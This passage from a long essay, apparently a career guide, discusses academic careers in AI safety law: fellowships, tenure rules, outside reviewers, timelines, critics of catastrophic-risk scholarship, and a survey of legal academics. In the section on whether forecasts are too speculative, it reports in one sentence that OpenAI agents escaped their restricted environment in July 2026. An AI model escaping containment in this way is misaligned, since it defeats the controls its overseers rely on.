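The University of Alabama School of Law offers a more conventional version, a post inside a law school with a senior colleague who works on the same subject. The school's *Law Visiting Professorship* advertises for its first AI Risk Governance Fellow, a junior scholar who would join Yonathan Arbel's initiative, preferably in 2026–27, and prepare for the tenure-track market. Neither Alabama nor LawAI, whose applications closed on 31 July 2026, appears to have announced whom it chose.

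LawAI's seasonal fellowships are much shorter. The summer fellowship pays fellows in the United States $2,000 a week, plus $10,000 if they move to Washington. The winter fellowship requires at least eight weeks of full-time remote work, according to LawAI's *Winter Research Fellowship*, and pays American fellows $1,500 a week, or $12,000 for eight weeks.

Competition for these places has grown quickly. LawAI received 6,089 applications for them in 2025, up from 638 in 2024. Part of the increase came from adding the winter programme, but the summer fellowship alone drew 4,971, almost eight times the previous year's total. Many people want to try the work, but these figures are a weaker guide to competition for professorships, since the applicants include undergraduates, Europeans and people who want jobs in government.

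CLAIR's retreats are another way to meet people in the field. A few days at a retreat won't replace a fellowship, but the field is so small that a newcomer could meet several of the professors most likely to read their drafts or write them a reference.

### Professors who changed subject

Most of the field's established professors already had teaching jobs when they took up AI risk, so they did not need a special fellowship. Gabriel Weil is the clearest example. He has a law degree from Georgetown and a master's in environmental law from Pace University. Before joining Touro's law school, he worked on climate policy, including at the White House Council on Environmental Quality, according to his Berkman Klein Center profile.

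Weil told AXRP that he had known about AI risk for more than a decade through the effective altruism and rationalist communities but had thought of it as a problem for engineers. In summer 2023 he joined PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from fields such as economics and philosophy into AI safety. He was the only lawyer among 15 to 20 fellows. A mentor from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, helped him with the technical side, and he spent the second half of the summer working with the group in Prague.

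Gabriel Weil posted his article on tort law and catastrophic AI risk the following January. He could work that fast because he already taught torts and was used to thinking about how to make polluters pay for the harm they cause. AI liability applies the same idea as a carbon tax. Open Philanthropy later gave him a grant that paid for a research assistant and extra travel, according to Touro Law's *Faculty Spotlight Gabriel Weil*. He is now an associate professor.

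Matthew Tokson made a smaller change. He still writes about police searches and the Fourth Amendment, but he also signed the 2024 research agenda and has written about AI regulation with Arbel. A professor can add AI risk in this way without asking anyone to treat AI safety law as its own subject, and can drop it if the articles don't go well.

Arbel, Salib and Kevin Frazier were likewise already law professors when they asked for money to organise a symposium on AI safety, according to Manifund. Frazier has since taken a fellow's post, so careers in this field don't always run from fellowship to professorship.

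This route carries the least risk, because the salary doesn't depend on whether a hiring committee takes catastrophic AI risk seriously. Its main drawback is that it takes so long. Someone who starts law school in 2027 would finish in 2030 and, with the typical gap of five to nine years, might not have a professorship until 2035 or later. That is a long wait for anyone who expects the most important decisions about AI in the next few years. The route suits people who are already professors, or close to becoming one, much better than it suits first-year students.

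### Fellows and institute researchers

There is almost no track record yet for people seeking a first post with AI risk as their main subject. If LawAI's first academic fellows apply in the autumn of 2027, their results will appear in the spring of 2028. A single group of fellows will be too small to show much, since one person's result could change the overall placement rate.

Eric Martínez, who helped found the Legal Priorities Project, has taken the conventional step of becoming a fellow and instructor at a law school, the University of Chicago. He also serves on LawAI's board. Chicago has recently been successful in placing candidates, so he is in a strong position to look for a permanent job. His choice also suggests that even a founder of an institute can benefit from a law school fellowship, although one person's career is very weak evidence.

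Christoph Winter is the best-known person to hold posts at both an institute and a university. He founded and still directs LawAI, and is now an assistant professor of law and AI at Cambridge. Noam Kolt was an affiliate of the Legal Priorities Project by 2023 and now teaches at the Hebrew University. Both had published substantial work, and Winter also led an organisation. A junior researcher who spends three years writing policy memos for LawAI would have neither advantage, and American hiring committees would mostly want law review articles.

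LawAI's alumni have more often taken jobs other than teaching law. Only one of the three featured in its annual report is a professor, Henry Thompson, who has an economics doctorate and teaches economics at the University of Mississippi. His LawAI project used a simple economic model to argue that budgets and government penalties could make AI agents behave normally even if their goals were badly wrong.

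The other two became researchers at LawAI. One of them, Alexandra Jumper, has a record that many law faculties would like: a Harvard law degree with honours, work on the Harvard Law Review, two federal clerkships, and jobs at a law firm and the State Department. People with her qualifications can choose either career, and institutes can hire them at any time of year.

### Britain, the European Union and Israel

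In Britain, universities advertise each post separately, and a new lecturer in law normally has a doctorate or is about to finish one. Clerkships matter little. The route can be shorter than in the United States because students can start a law degree at 18. Someone who spends three years on that degree, one on a master's and three or four on a doctorate would be a plausible candidate at about 26. An American who takes no breaks in their education finishes law school at about 25 and typically gets a first permanent post between 30 and 34.

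British law schools are also fairly open to people from other subjects. A computer scientist can take a master's degree in law and then a doctorate without qualifying as a lawyer, which would be unusual in the United States. That person can do research and teach but would need further exams to practise. Posts that combine law and AI, like Winter's at Cambridge, attract such candidates but are rare.

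Careers in the EU depend heavily on the country. A doctorate is standard, and in Germany a future professor has traditionally had to write a second major work, the *Habilitation*. Most posts involve teaching national law in the national language, so a French specialist in contract law can't easily move to Poland. Research on frontier models is more portable because the AI Act applies in all 27 member states.

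A university may not be the obvious choice for a European who mainly wants to influence that regulation. Two former researchers from LawAI, a small institute, joined the European AI Office in 2025, and two more, along with a former summer fellow, had accepted jobs there for 2026.

Israel's system is closer to the American one. Its universities have tenure tracks, and its law professors often publish in American law reviews, as Kolt does. But candidates usually need a doctorate, and many study or do research abroad before they apply. Israel has few law faculties and most teaching is in Hebrew, so the route is realistic mainly for Israelis. Kolt's joint post in law and computer science would be hard to copy anywhere, because a candidate has to satisfy two departments with different standards for good research.

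## What does tenure reward, and does it fit this work?

A new law professor usually has about five years to produce the work that colleagues will judge when they decide whether to offer a permanent job. Anyone they refuse can usually stay one more year but then has to leave.

Columbia and Georgetown, two of the traditional top 14 law schools, set no minimum number of articles. Columbia Law School's *Relevant Rules Pursuant to Faculty Promotion and Tenure* (2014) call for "a number of works" that show a capacity for a career of scholarship. Georgetown University Law Center's *Standards for Tenure and Promotion* (2014) require candidates to show that they could keep up the pace expected of tenured professors, about one substantial article a year. Two lower-ranked schools give numbers. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Promotion and Tenure Reviews*, amended in 2025, require the equivalent of at least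 two articles, and the University of Memphis's *Promotion and Tenure Guidelines* normally require two full-length articles.

| School | Articles | Co-authored work | Outside reviewers | Usual time of review | Vote needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia Law School | No fixed number | No specific rule | No fixed number | Fifth year | Two-thirds |
| Georgetown University Law Center | No fixed number | No specific rule | At least two for each piece | Fourth year or later | Majority |
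| Lewis & Clark Law School | Two or the equivalent | Counts if candidates can show what they contributed | At least three for recently hired professors | Fifth or sixth year | Majority |
| University of Memphis | Two full-length, or the equivalent | Does not normally count towards the two | Three sought for each major work | Sixth year | Majority |

The Columbia and Georgetown rules are twelve years old, so some details may have changed.

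Most professors write more than two articles in five years. Chilton's *Law Professors' Research Records Across Time and Law Schools* found that professors who got tenure at the 100 highest-ranked schools in 2007 had published about six articles by then, up from about three in 1970. Georgetown, Lewis & Clark and Memphis give little or no credit towards tenure for work from before the appointment, though Memphis can agree to count it when hiring. A fellow who spends two years on an article about AI liability can use it to get a job, but will then need new articles for tenure.

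All four schools also judge teaching, through student evaluations and colleagues' visits to classes, and expect service such as committee work. These duties take up most of the week. AALS's *Highlights from the American Law School Faculty Study* (2024) reports that 60 per cent of the 1,890 law professors surveyed in autumn 2023 spent no more than a quarter of their time on scholarship. Among those who had taught for five years or less, 46 per cent spent more than half their time on teaching. A new torts professor who wants to write about catastrophic AI risk may therefore have little more than a day a week to do it.

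### How often law schools refuse tenure

American law schools rarely refuse tenure. According to *Rethinking Law School Tenure Standards* (Chilton, Masur and Rozema, 2021), 95 per cent of tenure-track hires receive it. By comparison, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences refused 29 per cent of candidates over a recent two-year period and 17 to 20 per cent in earlier years (*Harvard Faculty Discuss Tenure Denials*, Harvard Magazine).

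The 95 per cent figure is approximate and isn't broken down by research subject, and the study's main data cover only people who got tenure by 2007. If all 13 or so professors connected with the field's organisations came up for tenure, we would expect fewer than one refusal at a 5 per cent refusal rate. The field is therefore too small for anyone to tell from its tenure record whether writing about catastrophic AI risk hurts a candidate.

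Chilton and his co-authors wanted law schools to deny tenure more often. They estimated that matching the denial rate of hard-science departments, which is about 30 percentage points higher, could more than double the median professor's later academic impact, measured by citations. Simkovic (2019), in *Raising tenure standards is no free lunch*, replied to an early version of their paper that the idea was plausible but that denying more people tenure has drawbacks. In his blog post *Rethinking Law School Tenure Standards*, Chilton blames rare denials for making it so hard to enter law teaching or move to a better school, since few posts open up when few professors have to leave.

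For someone who wants to study AI risk, getting hired is therefore a much bigger obstacle than getting tenure. Untenured professors also probably have more freedom to choose unusual subjects than they think, provided they publish enough and teach well.

### Policy papers, bills and joint articles

Schools favour articles over policy work. At Lewis & Clark, white papers, legal briefs and testimony to legislatures can supplement articles but not replace them. Several short works can together count as one article, but only if they are academic, such as essays or book chapters. Even an excellent 40-page LawAI report on emergency powers would not qualify.

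Georgetown gives some weight to briefs submitted to courts and to publications for professional organisations, though none of this is enough alone. It also counts proposed statutes if they come from its clinics, where students do legal work under supervision, and it accepts that work on law reform may slow a professor's writing in some years. Memphis considers government reports published under the professor's name, and treats usefulness to judges and legislators as one sign of good scholarship. It also counts unpaid work for a legislature as service. At most of these schools, a professor who drafts an AI safety bill would get some credit but would still need to publish the required articles.

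The treatment of joint work varies more, which matters in this field because four of nine of its main articles in general law reviews have more than one author. Memphis normally requires two articles written alone. Noam Kolt's articles on black swans and AI agents would meet that requirement, but Peter Salib's 88-page article on AI rights would not count towards it, because he wrote it with a philosopher. Memphis allows exceptions for work of equivalent effort, and it may consider joint articles if the candidate identifies which parts they wrote, though two people who built a game theory model together might struggle to do that.

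Lewis & Clark handles this better. Candidates who can't separate their part can describe their contribution to the whole, and the school asks the co-authors to estimate it. This is practical for an article with two authors, but the 2026 paper on legal alignment has 17, so the school could have to ask 16 people.

It can also be unclear how technical research counts toward tenure. Lewis & Clark accepts articles in other disciplines' peer-reviewed journals and lists the use of technical knowledge among its criteria, but its rules don't mention the conferences where computer scientists publish. A lawyer planning to help test whether AI agents commit fraud would be wise to ask the dean first how the school would count the paper.

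Some universities now recruit for this kind of collaboration. In its *Assistant Professor* advertisement for 2026–27, the University of Houston Law Center sought a tenure-track specialist in AI as part of a university-wide scheme for interdisciplinary research. The post covers AI in general, so it doesn't show demand for people who study catastrophic AI risk.

Suppose a new professor spends five years writing one article alone, one with a computer scientist, three policy reports and a draft bill. At Lewis & Clark she would probably meet the minimum. At Memphis she would normally be one article short. At Columbia or Georgetown her case would depend heavily on how good the two articles were, and at Georgetown the faculty might also doubt that she could write an article a year. If she wrote a second solo article instead of the three reports, she would be safer at all four schools.

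### Does an unusual subject help or hurt?

The written standards reward originality. Georgetown looks for ideas that are "both original and important". Lewis & Clark considers the significance of the subject and gives credit for describing new social challenges and how law might meet them. An article on legal duties for AI agents would fit both descriptions well.

Columbia's tenure criteria could be an obstacle. The university appends its own criteria to the law school's rules, and it wants tenured professors to be leaders, or likely future leaders, in a field that is "intellectually vital and important to the University". A sceptical colleague could accept that a candidate leads the study of AI catastrophe but deny that the field meets this standard. Presenting the candidate as a scholar of constitutional or tort law would avoid the argument.

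Legal scholars can clearly place articles on catastrophic AI risk in good law reviews. Peter N. Salib's faculty page at the University of Houston Law Center lists articles in the law reviews of Chicago, Virginia, Michigan, Northwestern and Texas, among others, and at least the Virginia article is about the danger from advanced AI. But nobody knows where he would have placed an equally good article on an ordinary subject, so his record shows only that the topic needn't prevent success.

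Its effect on outside reviews is even harder to establish, because schools usually keep the letters confidential. A reviewer might admire an article's originality or think its premise is fantasy. An article probably does better if its legal argument still works for a reader who doubts the forecast. For example, most tort scholars could judge Weil's claims about punitive damages without deciding how likely extinction is.

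### Who can review the candidate?

Independent tenure reviewers are scarce in a field where most people know each other. The University of Houston's *Promotion and Tenure Guidelines 2026-2027* (2026) bar co-authors, former collaborators, mentors and close friends from writing a candidate's review letters. Reviewers must also have tenure at a comparable research university, which rules out researchers at institutes such as LawAI. A candidate's file usually contains four to six letters and must contain at least three. These rules apply to the whole university, and the University of Houston Law Center may adopt stricter rules but not looser ones.

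Salib is an associate professor, and only full professors may review him for promotion to full professor. About four other professors seem to work mainly on large-scale AI risk, and none of them could currently write a review letter for him. Yonathan Arbel and Kolt are ruled out because they have coauthored work with him, Gabriel Weil is an associate professor, and Christoph Winter is an assistant professor.

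The school would instead have to ask specialists in constitutional law, contracts or technology law. Columbia's university criteria are similar. For a candidate in a narrow field, the university may ask established scholars who can judge the work's contribution to the wider discipline. Columbia also warns against defining the field so narrowly that reviewers have nobody to compare the candidate with. Outside review may be healthy, because friends who share assumptions could easily overrate each other's work. But outside reviewers may miss errors about AI, just as student editors may.

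Memphis tries to get three reviews for each substantial work, so two articles could need as many as six reviewers. It pays reviewers because it has trouble finding them. Candidates can usually suggest some reviewers, and at Houston about half of those invited come from the candidate's list. A junior scholar therefore has a reason to keep a few senior professors well informed about their work without ever coauthoring with them. The field's joint papers and retreats are useful in other ways, but each new collaboration can remove a possible reviewer.

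### Did the founders wait for tenure?

In theory, tenure lets professors write about speculative subjects without risking their jobs, but several of the field's founders began this work without it. Two assistant professors and a fellow were among the eight people who signed the research agenda in March 2024, and all three almost certainly lacked tenure. Some of the four associate professors who signed may have lacked it too.

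Salib now has tenure, but he probably wrote his article on AI rights with Simon Goldstein before he got it. The University of Houston Law Center hired him as an assistant professor, apparently in 2021, and listed AI among his fields. He and Goldstein posted the article in August 2024, about three years later. Houston normally reviews professors for tenure in their sixth year, though it can do so earlier. Weil was also an assistant professor when he took up AI risk in 2023.

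None of the founders appears to have published an account of how tenure affected their choice of subject. The dates show that tenure wasn't necessary for these people, but not how many others avoided the subject for fear of a hostile tenure vote. Salib has since moved further from the standard law review article, with a forthcoming book on AI rights and experimental research on AI behaviour for a computer science conference. Tenure may have made that easier, or he may simply have pursued the questions the subject raised.

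### Is the path too slow?

Getting an American law degree and then a first tenure-track post usually takes eight to 12 years. In the AALS survey, 62 per cent of tenured professors had received tenure five to seven years after they began teaching. Another 18 per cent got it within four years, and 20 per cent took more than seven. The path from starting law school to tenure therefore usually takes 13 to 19 years.

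| Position in 2027 | Likely start of a tenure-track post | Likely tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting law school | 2035–2039 | 2040–2046 |
| Finishing law school | 2032–2036 | 2037–2043 |
| Starting a two-year fellowship | 2029 | 2034–2036 |
| Starting a tenure-track post | 2027 | 2032–2034 |

These dates assume that the person gets a post, which many candidates don't. The survey also makes recent graduates' path to teaching look shorter than it is, because it couldn't include those who will begin teaching later. This affects the finding that 75 per cent of professors who got their law degrees between 2010 and 2023 began teaching within nine years.

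AI has been changing much faster than professors get tenure. A professor who started at Columbia in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released, would not come up for tenure until spring 2027. By 2025, models' best grades on law school exams had already risen from Bs to A+s. If AI transforms the world within ten years, as Winter and Bullock think it may, a student who starts law school in 2027 might get her first professorship at about the time this happens, and tenure several years later.

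One reply is that scholars can influence debate long before tenure. Weil's first article on AI liability drew published responses while it was still a draft, and Ben Gil Friedman was a law student when he published his proposal for sharing liability among AI companies. These cases are good evidence that tenure isn't needed to take part, but weaker evidence for choosing a professorship, since Friedman had no academic post and LawAI's researchers publish without one.

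The other reply is that law will need experts for decades. Courts have only begun to hear lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, and the EU has only recently been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models. Legal questions can also stay open for a long time. In 2022, scholars were still competing for prizes on a question Posner had raised in 2004. If progress slows, or if governments get through the next decade safely, somebody will have to teach the subject and fix badly drafted laws. But this depends on people still doing most legal research in the 2040s, which is hard to predict when models already do so well on law exams.

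The choice between these views depends on when the most important decisions will be made. Suppose a student thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that governments and companies will make them before she becomes a professor, and that a job at an institute would let her contribute in time either way. The professorship would then have to be about 1.7 times as useful as the institute job in the remaining 60 per cent of cases to match it. That figure is too high, because she could also publish as a student and as a fellow. But the calculation helps explain why the delay is a serious objection for someone starting law school and a much weaker one for a torts professor who could begin an article on AI next month.

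## How have other technology law scholars received the field?

Technology law scholars comment on drafts in this field and may review its members for tenure, so their opinion matters to anyone considering the career. Only a few prominent ones have published a clear view on catastrophic AI risk. They have mostly criticised AI companies, philosophers and regulators, and have said little about the legal scholars who study it.

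### Does catastrophe distract from present harms?

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, has argued since at least 2017 that concern about AI catastrophe distracts from the harm AI is already doing. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Calo, 2017) set out the main questions AI raised for governments, from privacy to lost jobs, and ended with a section on "the AI apocalypse". He thought the best argument against dwelling on an apocalypse was opportunity cost, because officials who worried about extinction would have less time for existing harms, and research on those harms might lose investment.

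In May 2023, three months before it hosted the field's founding workshop, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many signatories were AI developers. In an essay for the science magazine Undark, Calo accepted that most of them were sincere but thought the statement served their industry's interests. He argued that correcting biased systems or cutting energy use takes staff and money, while warning about a distant threat costs a company very little. He also wrote that "doomsaying is great marketing", because a product that could end humanity must be powerful. He expected the statement to lead to little more than vague white papers, workshops, and donations to computer scientists who spoke "the language of longtermism".

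The field's liability proposals are a good answer to the charge that it helps AI companies. Gabriel Weil told AXRP that he was arguing for more liability, which would be less friendly to big AI companies. A patient harmed by an advanced model could also sue under his strict liability rule, whether or not the model threatened anyone else.

Calo anticipated the reply that people can worry about both kinds of harm. He agreed in theory but pointed out that money and attention are finite. Nobody appears to have measured whether work on catastrophe has taken resources from work on bias or surveillance. It has clearly not kept other harms off legislative agendas, since American states considered bills on deepfakes as well as rogue systems in 2025. The trade-off is more real inside a law school, where a faculty with one post in AI law can't hire both a specialist in catastrophic risk and one in police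 facial recognition.

The distinction between present and future harm has also become less clear. In 2023 an AI-assisted attack on a hospital's computers might have seemed speculative. Models can now find the security flaws that such attacks exploit, and the same safeguards might prevent both small and disastrous attacks. Calo's objection is therefore weaker against work on cyberattacks, but it still applies to work that concerns only the distant future.

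### Are the forecasts too speculative?

In 2017 Calo considered three ways AI might kill everyone. The first was that an AI system would decide to. He reported that the mainstream AI community thought people were hundreds of years from knowing how to build a machine that could form an intent to harm. The second was an accident, such as a system that destroys the Earth while mining materials for paperclips. He thought it unlikely that a machine could be clever enough to defeat humanity but too primitive to question such a goal. The third was that people would use AI to attack society. He found this more worrying, but saw only a narrow path from such an attack to extinction. He conceded that even a remote chance of extinction deserved some attention.

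Calo also gave weight to who was issuing the warnings. In 2017 he noted the argument that they came almost entirely from people who had never worked in AI, such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. In 2023, when many of the people giving warnings did build AI, he treated their commercial interests as a reason for suspicion. Both suspicions are reasonable, but together they discount nearly everyone who might give a warning, and evidence about what AI systems can do is a better guide than the motives of the people describing them.

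That evidence now counts against him. He wrote in 2017 that nothing in the technical literature pointed towards modelling the full intelligence of even a lower mammal. In 2023 he saw no obvious path from chatbots to an AI that could "circumvent our every effort to contain it". The escape of OpenAI agents from their restricted environment in July 2026 makes such a path much easier to imagine, though the agents did not defeat every effort to contain them. His timeline now looks far too long, but his doubt that a serious attack would go on to kill everyone is harder to dismiss.

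Others opposed regulating AI for existential risks. *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on AI, finds "an overwhelming case" against doing so at that time. The handbook came out four months before ChatGPT, so the case may no longer hold for models that can plan and act.

Matthew Tokson, who signed the 2024 research agenda, gave the most direct reply from within the field. His *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) responds to two computer scientists who argued that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs about AI. Tokson replied that their principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. Governments already regulate pandemics, climate change and genetic modification without exact figures for the risk.

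Tokson recommends a "maximin" strategy, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose safety tests would cost $50 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The worst outcome with the tests is a loss of $50 billion, so maximin favours them however unlikely the catastrophe is. Comparing average costs also favours them, but only if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.5 per cent. An official who has heard guesses between 1 and 50 per cent can therefore act without waiting for a better estimate.

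The argument is weaker if the tests are imperfect. If they stopped only one catastrophe in ten, the break-even chance would rise to 5 per cent, which is within the range of guesses, so the decision would again depend on the estimate. Strict maximin would even rule out the tests, because the worst outcome would then be a catastrophe plus the cost of the tests. Tokson treats any regulation that reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk as justified under maximin, but that conclusion depends on some judgment of how likely the catastrophe is and how much the regulation helps.

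He does suggest a way to estimate the likelihood. An expert can consider separately whether anyone will build an AI system more capable than people, whether its goals will conflict with theirs, and whether it will then wipe them out. Each question has some precedent. For example, machines already beat people at chess, companies often fail to do what their owners want, and invasive species have driven native animals to extinction. Multiplying the three probabilities gives an estimate of the overall risk.

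This is more than guesswork, but multiplying the probabilities also multiplies their errors. If each of the three probabilities could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent, their product could be anywhere from 0.8 to 51 per cent. The estimate also depends on which precedents are chosen. Comparing AI with earlier technologies, none of which has caused human extinction, would give a much lower starting number.

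Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he writes, a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more. But if the median was 5 per cent, as Ben Gil Friedman cites, at least half of the experts gave a figure of 5 per cent or less. Either number would justify concern, but the discrepancy is a good reason not to base a legal argument on a single survey.

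### What risk regulation leaves out

Margot Kaminski of the University of Colorado has a more technical objection. Risk regulation means rules that make companies assess and reduce dangers, mostly before anyone is harmed, through tools such as audits and impact assessments. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski 2023) examines its use in the EU's draft AI Act, European data protection law and several American proposals. The paper covers AI in general, with examples such as self-driving cars and hiring software, but its criticisms also apply to many proposals for frontier AI.

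She argues that risk regulation brings "policy baggage" from the fields where it developed. Regulators who use it usually assume that companies will release the technology and consider only how to fix it. It works best on harms that officials can count, and it can hide political choices inside technical ones. It rarely compensates victims, and its lighter forms lack the feedback that lawsuits provide.

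Her point about counting applies unusually to catastrophes, because the deaths in a pandemic are easy to count but nobody can say with confidence how likely an AI-assisted pandemic is. Police surveillance is certain to occur, but its harm to the people watched is hard to quantify. An agency that ranked dangers by expected deaths would always put the pandemic first, even if its estimate of the probability was poor.

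Engineers can test how much a model helps a novice make a virus, but deciding how much help is too much is a political choice, and they have no special authority to make it. If a standards committee sets that limit in a technical annex, legislators may never debate it.

Kaminski distinguishes at least four models of risk regulation. The last column of the table applies each one to frontier AI.

| Model | How it works | What it might mean for a frontier developer |
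|---|---|---|
| Quantitative assessment, from American agencies of the 1960s to 1980s | Experts put numbers on the danger | An agency sets a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe |
| Democratic oversight, as in American environmental review | The public can examine the expected effects of a project | The developer publishes its assessment and takes comments before a large training run |
| The British version | Regulators concentrate on the greatest risks | Inspectors spend most of their time on the most capable models |
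| Enterprise risk management, as in US government standards for AI | A company manages its own risks under flexible standards | The developer writes and follows its own safety policy |

A legislature that says it wants "risk-based" AI law could mean any of these, and the first would restrict a company far more than the last.

Several members of the field share Kaminski's doubts. Weil wants liability at the centre partly because regulators don't know which precautions work. In her abstract, Kaminski suggests considering conditional licensing, liability and design mandates, which resemble proposals by Chinmayi Sharma, Weil and Cullen O'Keefe. She also recognises the case for acting early, writing in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* that AI harms tend to be systemic, that victims may struggle to prove causation, and that some harms have not happened yet. These views don't amount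 to an endorsement of AI safety law, but she and scholars in the field could work on the same bill.

Her criticism has held up better than Calo's because it doesn't depend on what AI can do. It may become more pressing as models become more capable, since governments will be tempted to adopt whatever safety standards the companies have already written.

### Does talk of AI agents let companies off?

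Some critics worry about the habit of describing AI systems as if they were people. Calo warned in 2017 that people respond socially even to simple machines, and that policymakers need an accurate picture of what AI is. In his view, fear of an AI apocalypse partly reflects this tendency.

Describing AI this way can also affect who takes the blame. Suppose a benefits official uses an AI agent that wrongly stops a family's payments. If the law treats the agent as the one that broke a duty, the official can blame the agent, the supplier can blame the official's instructions, and the family may get nothing. Some participants at LawAI's workshop on law-following AI had a similar fear.

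The objection is weaker against O'Keefe's scheme, which would penalize people, and Weil's, which would make the developer pay. It is stronger against Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's plan to let AI systems own property, because a developer could argue that victims should sue the AI system, which might own very little. A legislature that adopted the plan would need to state clearly that the developer also remained liable.

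The word "agent" is harder to object to now that AI systems plan and carry out long tasks. But calling a system an agent doesn't settle who should pay for the harm it causes. A delivery driver is an agent who makes his own decisions, yet the law generally requires his employer to pay when he carelessly hits someone at work.

### Is existing law enough?

Other critics accept that AI will cause harm but trust general law to deal with it. They argue that judges can adapt old rules to AI, as they did to railways and cars. Winter and Bullock discuss a related position, Adam Thierer's "permissionless innovation", under which governments would do little more than enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock concede that governments have often regulated new technologies badly and that laws against speculative AI risks could look like a repeat of those mistakes.

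Scholars within the field disagree about how much existing law can do. Ketan Ramakrishnan, for example, defends negligence law. The critics' argument is convincing when a court can hear the claim and the company can pay for the injury, but not when the risk is uninsurable.

### A catastrophe that needs no superintelligence

*How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025, revised June 2026) is the gloomiest recent paper on AI by established technology law scholars, but it is about current AI systems rather than rogue machines. Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, professors at Boston University, argue that these systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the free press.

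Hartzog and Silbey describe three ways ordinary use of AI damages institutions. People hand skilled work to AI and lose the skill. They let AI make decisions that ought to involve argument and reflection. They also deal with machines instead of one another, which weakens the loyalty and trust that institutions need. A university might use AI to write lectures, mark essays and advise students. Each step would save time, but after ten years the university could have fewer people who knew the subject and fewer students who had debated it with them.

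They expect the damage when people use AI as its makers intended, and they stress that they don't see it as a neutral tool that bad people might misuse. They predict "social dissolution" unless rules limit AI's spread, which is close to the lasting social collapse that scholars of AI safety law count as a catastrophe. Noam Kolt has a very similar worry, that people will lose control of their own legal system, but he expects this to come from much more capable AI.

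At least some critics of AI companies accept that AI threatens society on an enormous scale, and they disagree with scholars of catastrophic risk mainly about how. The difference matters for policy because a test that stops a model from helping with biological weapons would do nothing to protect universities. Hartzog and Silbey's argument also raises some of the same doubts as the extinction forecasts. They infer a very large outcome from how AI works, and institutions have survived other technologies that made people lazy. A reviewer for Jotwell praised the paper's focus but thought that even readers with no enthusiasm for AI might "find a lot to disagree with".

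### Do the two groups meet?

Scholars of AI safety law and other technology law scholars meet at some conferences. The Legal Scholars Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence, which Matthew Sag and Charlotte Tschider founded in 2022, takes place at Emory University's law school each spring. By May 2026 it listed 58 past participants, most of whom work on other subjects. Five had helped build AI safety law: Yonathan Arbel, Kevin Frazier, Salib, Sharma and Weil. In March the list had only 46 names and did not include Arbel, Sharma or Weil, so those three probably first attended that April.

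The Roundtable has given a best-paper prize each year since 2022. Judging by their titles, none of the five winners is mainly about catastrophe, though the 2026 winner, Christina Lee's "AI Agents' Shadow Principals", shares a subject with Kolt's work on the law of agency. Calo, Kaminski, Hartzog and Silbey are not on the list of participants, although Kaminski co-wrote the first winning paper with two people who are. The list is good evidence that the field's members mix with other AI law scholars, but not that they mix with the field's best-known sceptics.

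The Privacy Law Scholars Conference, which Calo calls the leading workshop in privacy law, is a better test because many of its participants study present harms. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) thanks people who discussed his draft there in 2023 and at a consumer law conference. He also thanks Jonas Schuett and Matthijs Maas, who work on frontier AI, and an AI safety centre at Berkeley. At least one article about catastrophic risk therefore had readers from both groups before publication.

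Kaminski thanks participants at We Robot, a robotics law and policy conference, for help with her article. Nobody appears to have counted how many scholars in the field speak there. Arbel has what looks like a speaker profile at Silicon Flatirons, the Colorado centre where Kaminski has directed the privacy programme. This suggests some contact but doesn't show that the two have worked together.

Citations suggest a more divided reception. Hartzog and Silbey name 16 scholars who have "expertly depicted" the dangers of AI and automation, including Calo, Frank Pasquale and Andrew Selbst. None of the 16 wrote any of the field's main articles. The list shows whose work Hartzog and Silbey regard as central, but not what Pasquale or Selbst thinks about extinction. Hartzog and Silbey also thank Calo and three other technology law scholars for comments on their draft. Kaminski, however, cites Matthew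 Scherer's early article on AI regulation as an example of scholarship in favour of risk regulation.

This evidence comes from only a few footnotes. A proper study would count citations in both directions across hundreds of articles and account for their dates, since Kaminski posted her first draft in August 2022, before most of the field's articles existed.

Podcasts seem to bring the groups together more easily. Alan Rozenshtein, who has written about AI and presidential power, interviewed the two Boston professors in *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog 2026). In August the same Lawfare series featured Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for his warnings about advanced AI. A listener could hear both cases for alarm within five months, though Lawfare is receptive to the field because Salib is one of its editors.

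Public letters are less useful evidence so far. The signatories of the 2023 extinction statement included a former state supreme court justice, but one judge's support is weak evidence of what law professors think. Calo didn't support the statement, though he considered some of its signatories mentors or friends.

Scholars may disagree over method as much as over subject. Weil told AXRP that his method, the economic analysis of law, has a right-wing reputation and that much of the scepticism about it comes from progressives. He thought other scholars might need to argue for AI liability in different terms. A critic who cares about corporate power could support his rule without accepting any calculation of expected harm, because it makes powerful companies answer to the people they injure.

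### What legal academics told a survey

The best-known data on wider opinion come from Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter's survey about future generations. They questioned 516 legal academics at leading universities across the English-speaking world and released the results in early 2022, before ChatGPT. Riley Harris, who summarised the paper, reports that about 89 per cent of respondents were professors and 80 per cent were at least somewhat liberal.

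In the main questions, respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of various groups, and then how much it should. Martínez and Winter report in *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that the gap between the two ratings was larger for people living in the far future than for any other group, including animals and the environment. Respondents wanted people in the far future to have about as much protection as they thought people alive today already had.

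Almost three-quarters (74.5 per cent) agreed that law has feasible and predictable ways to influence the world more than 100 years from now. For more than 1,000 years, 40.9 per cent agreed, which was still more than disagreed. The survey also covered standing, the right to bring a lawsuit. The Environmental Law Institute reports the share of respondents who saw a reasonable legal basis for giving it to each group:

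| Group | Share |
|---|---|
| People inside the country | 99% |
| People outside the country | 90% |
| The environment | 74% |
| People living up to 100 years from now | 68% |
| Non-human animals | 59% |
| People living more than 100 years from now | 51% |

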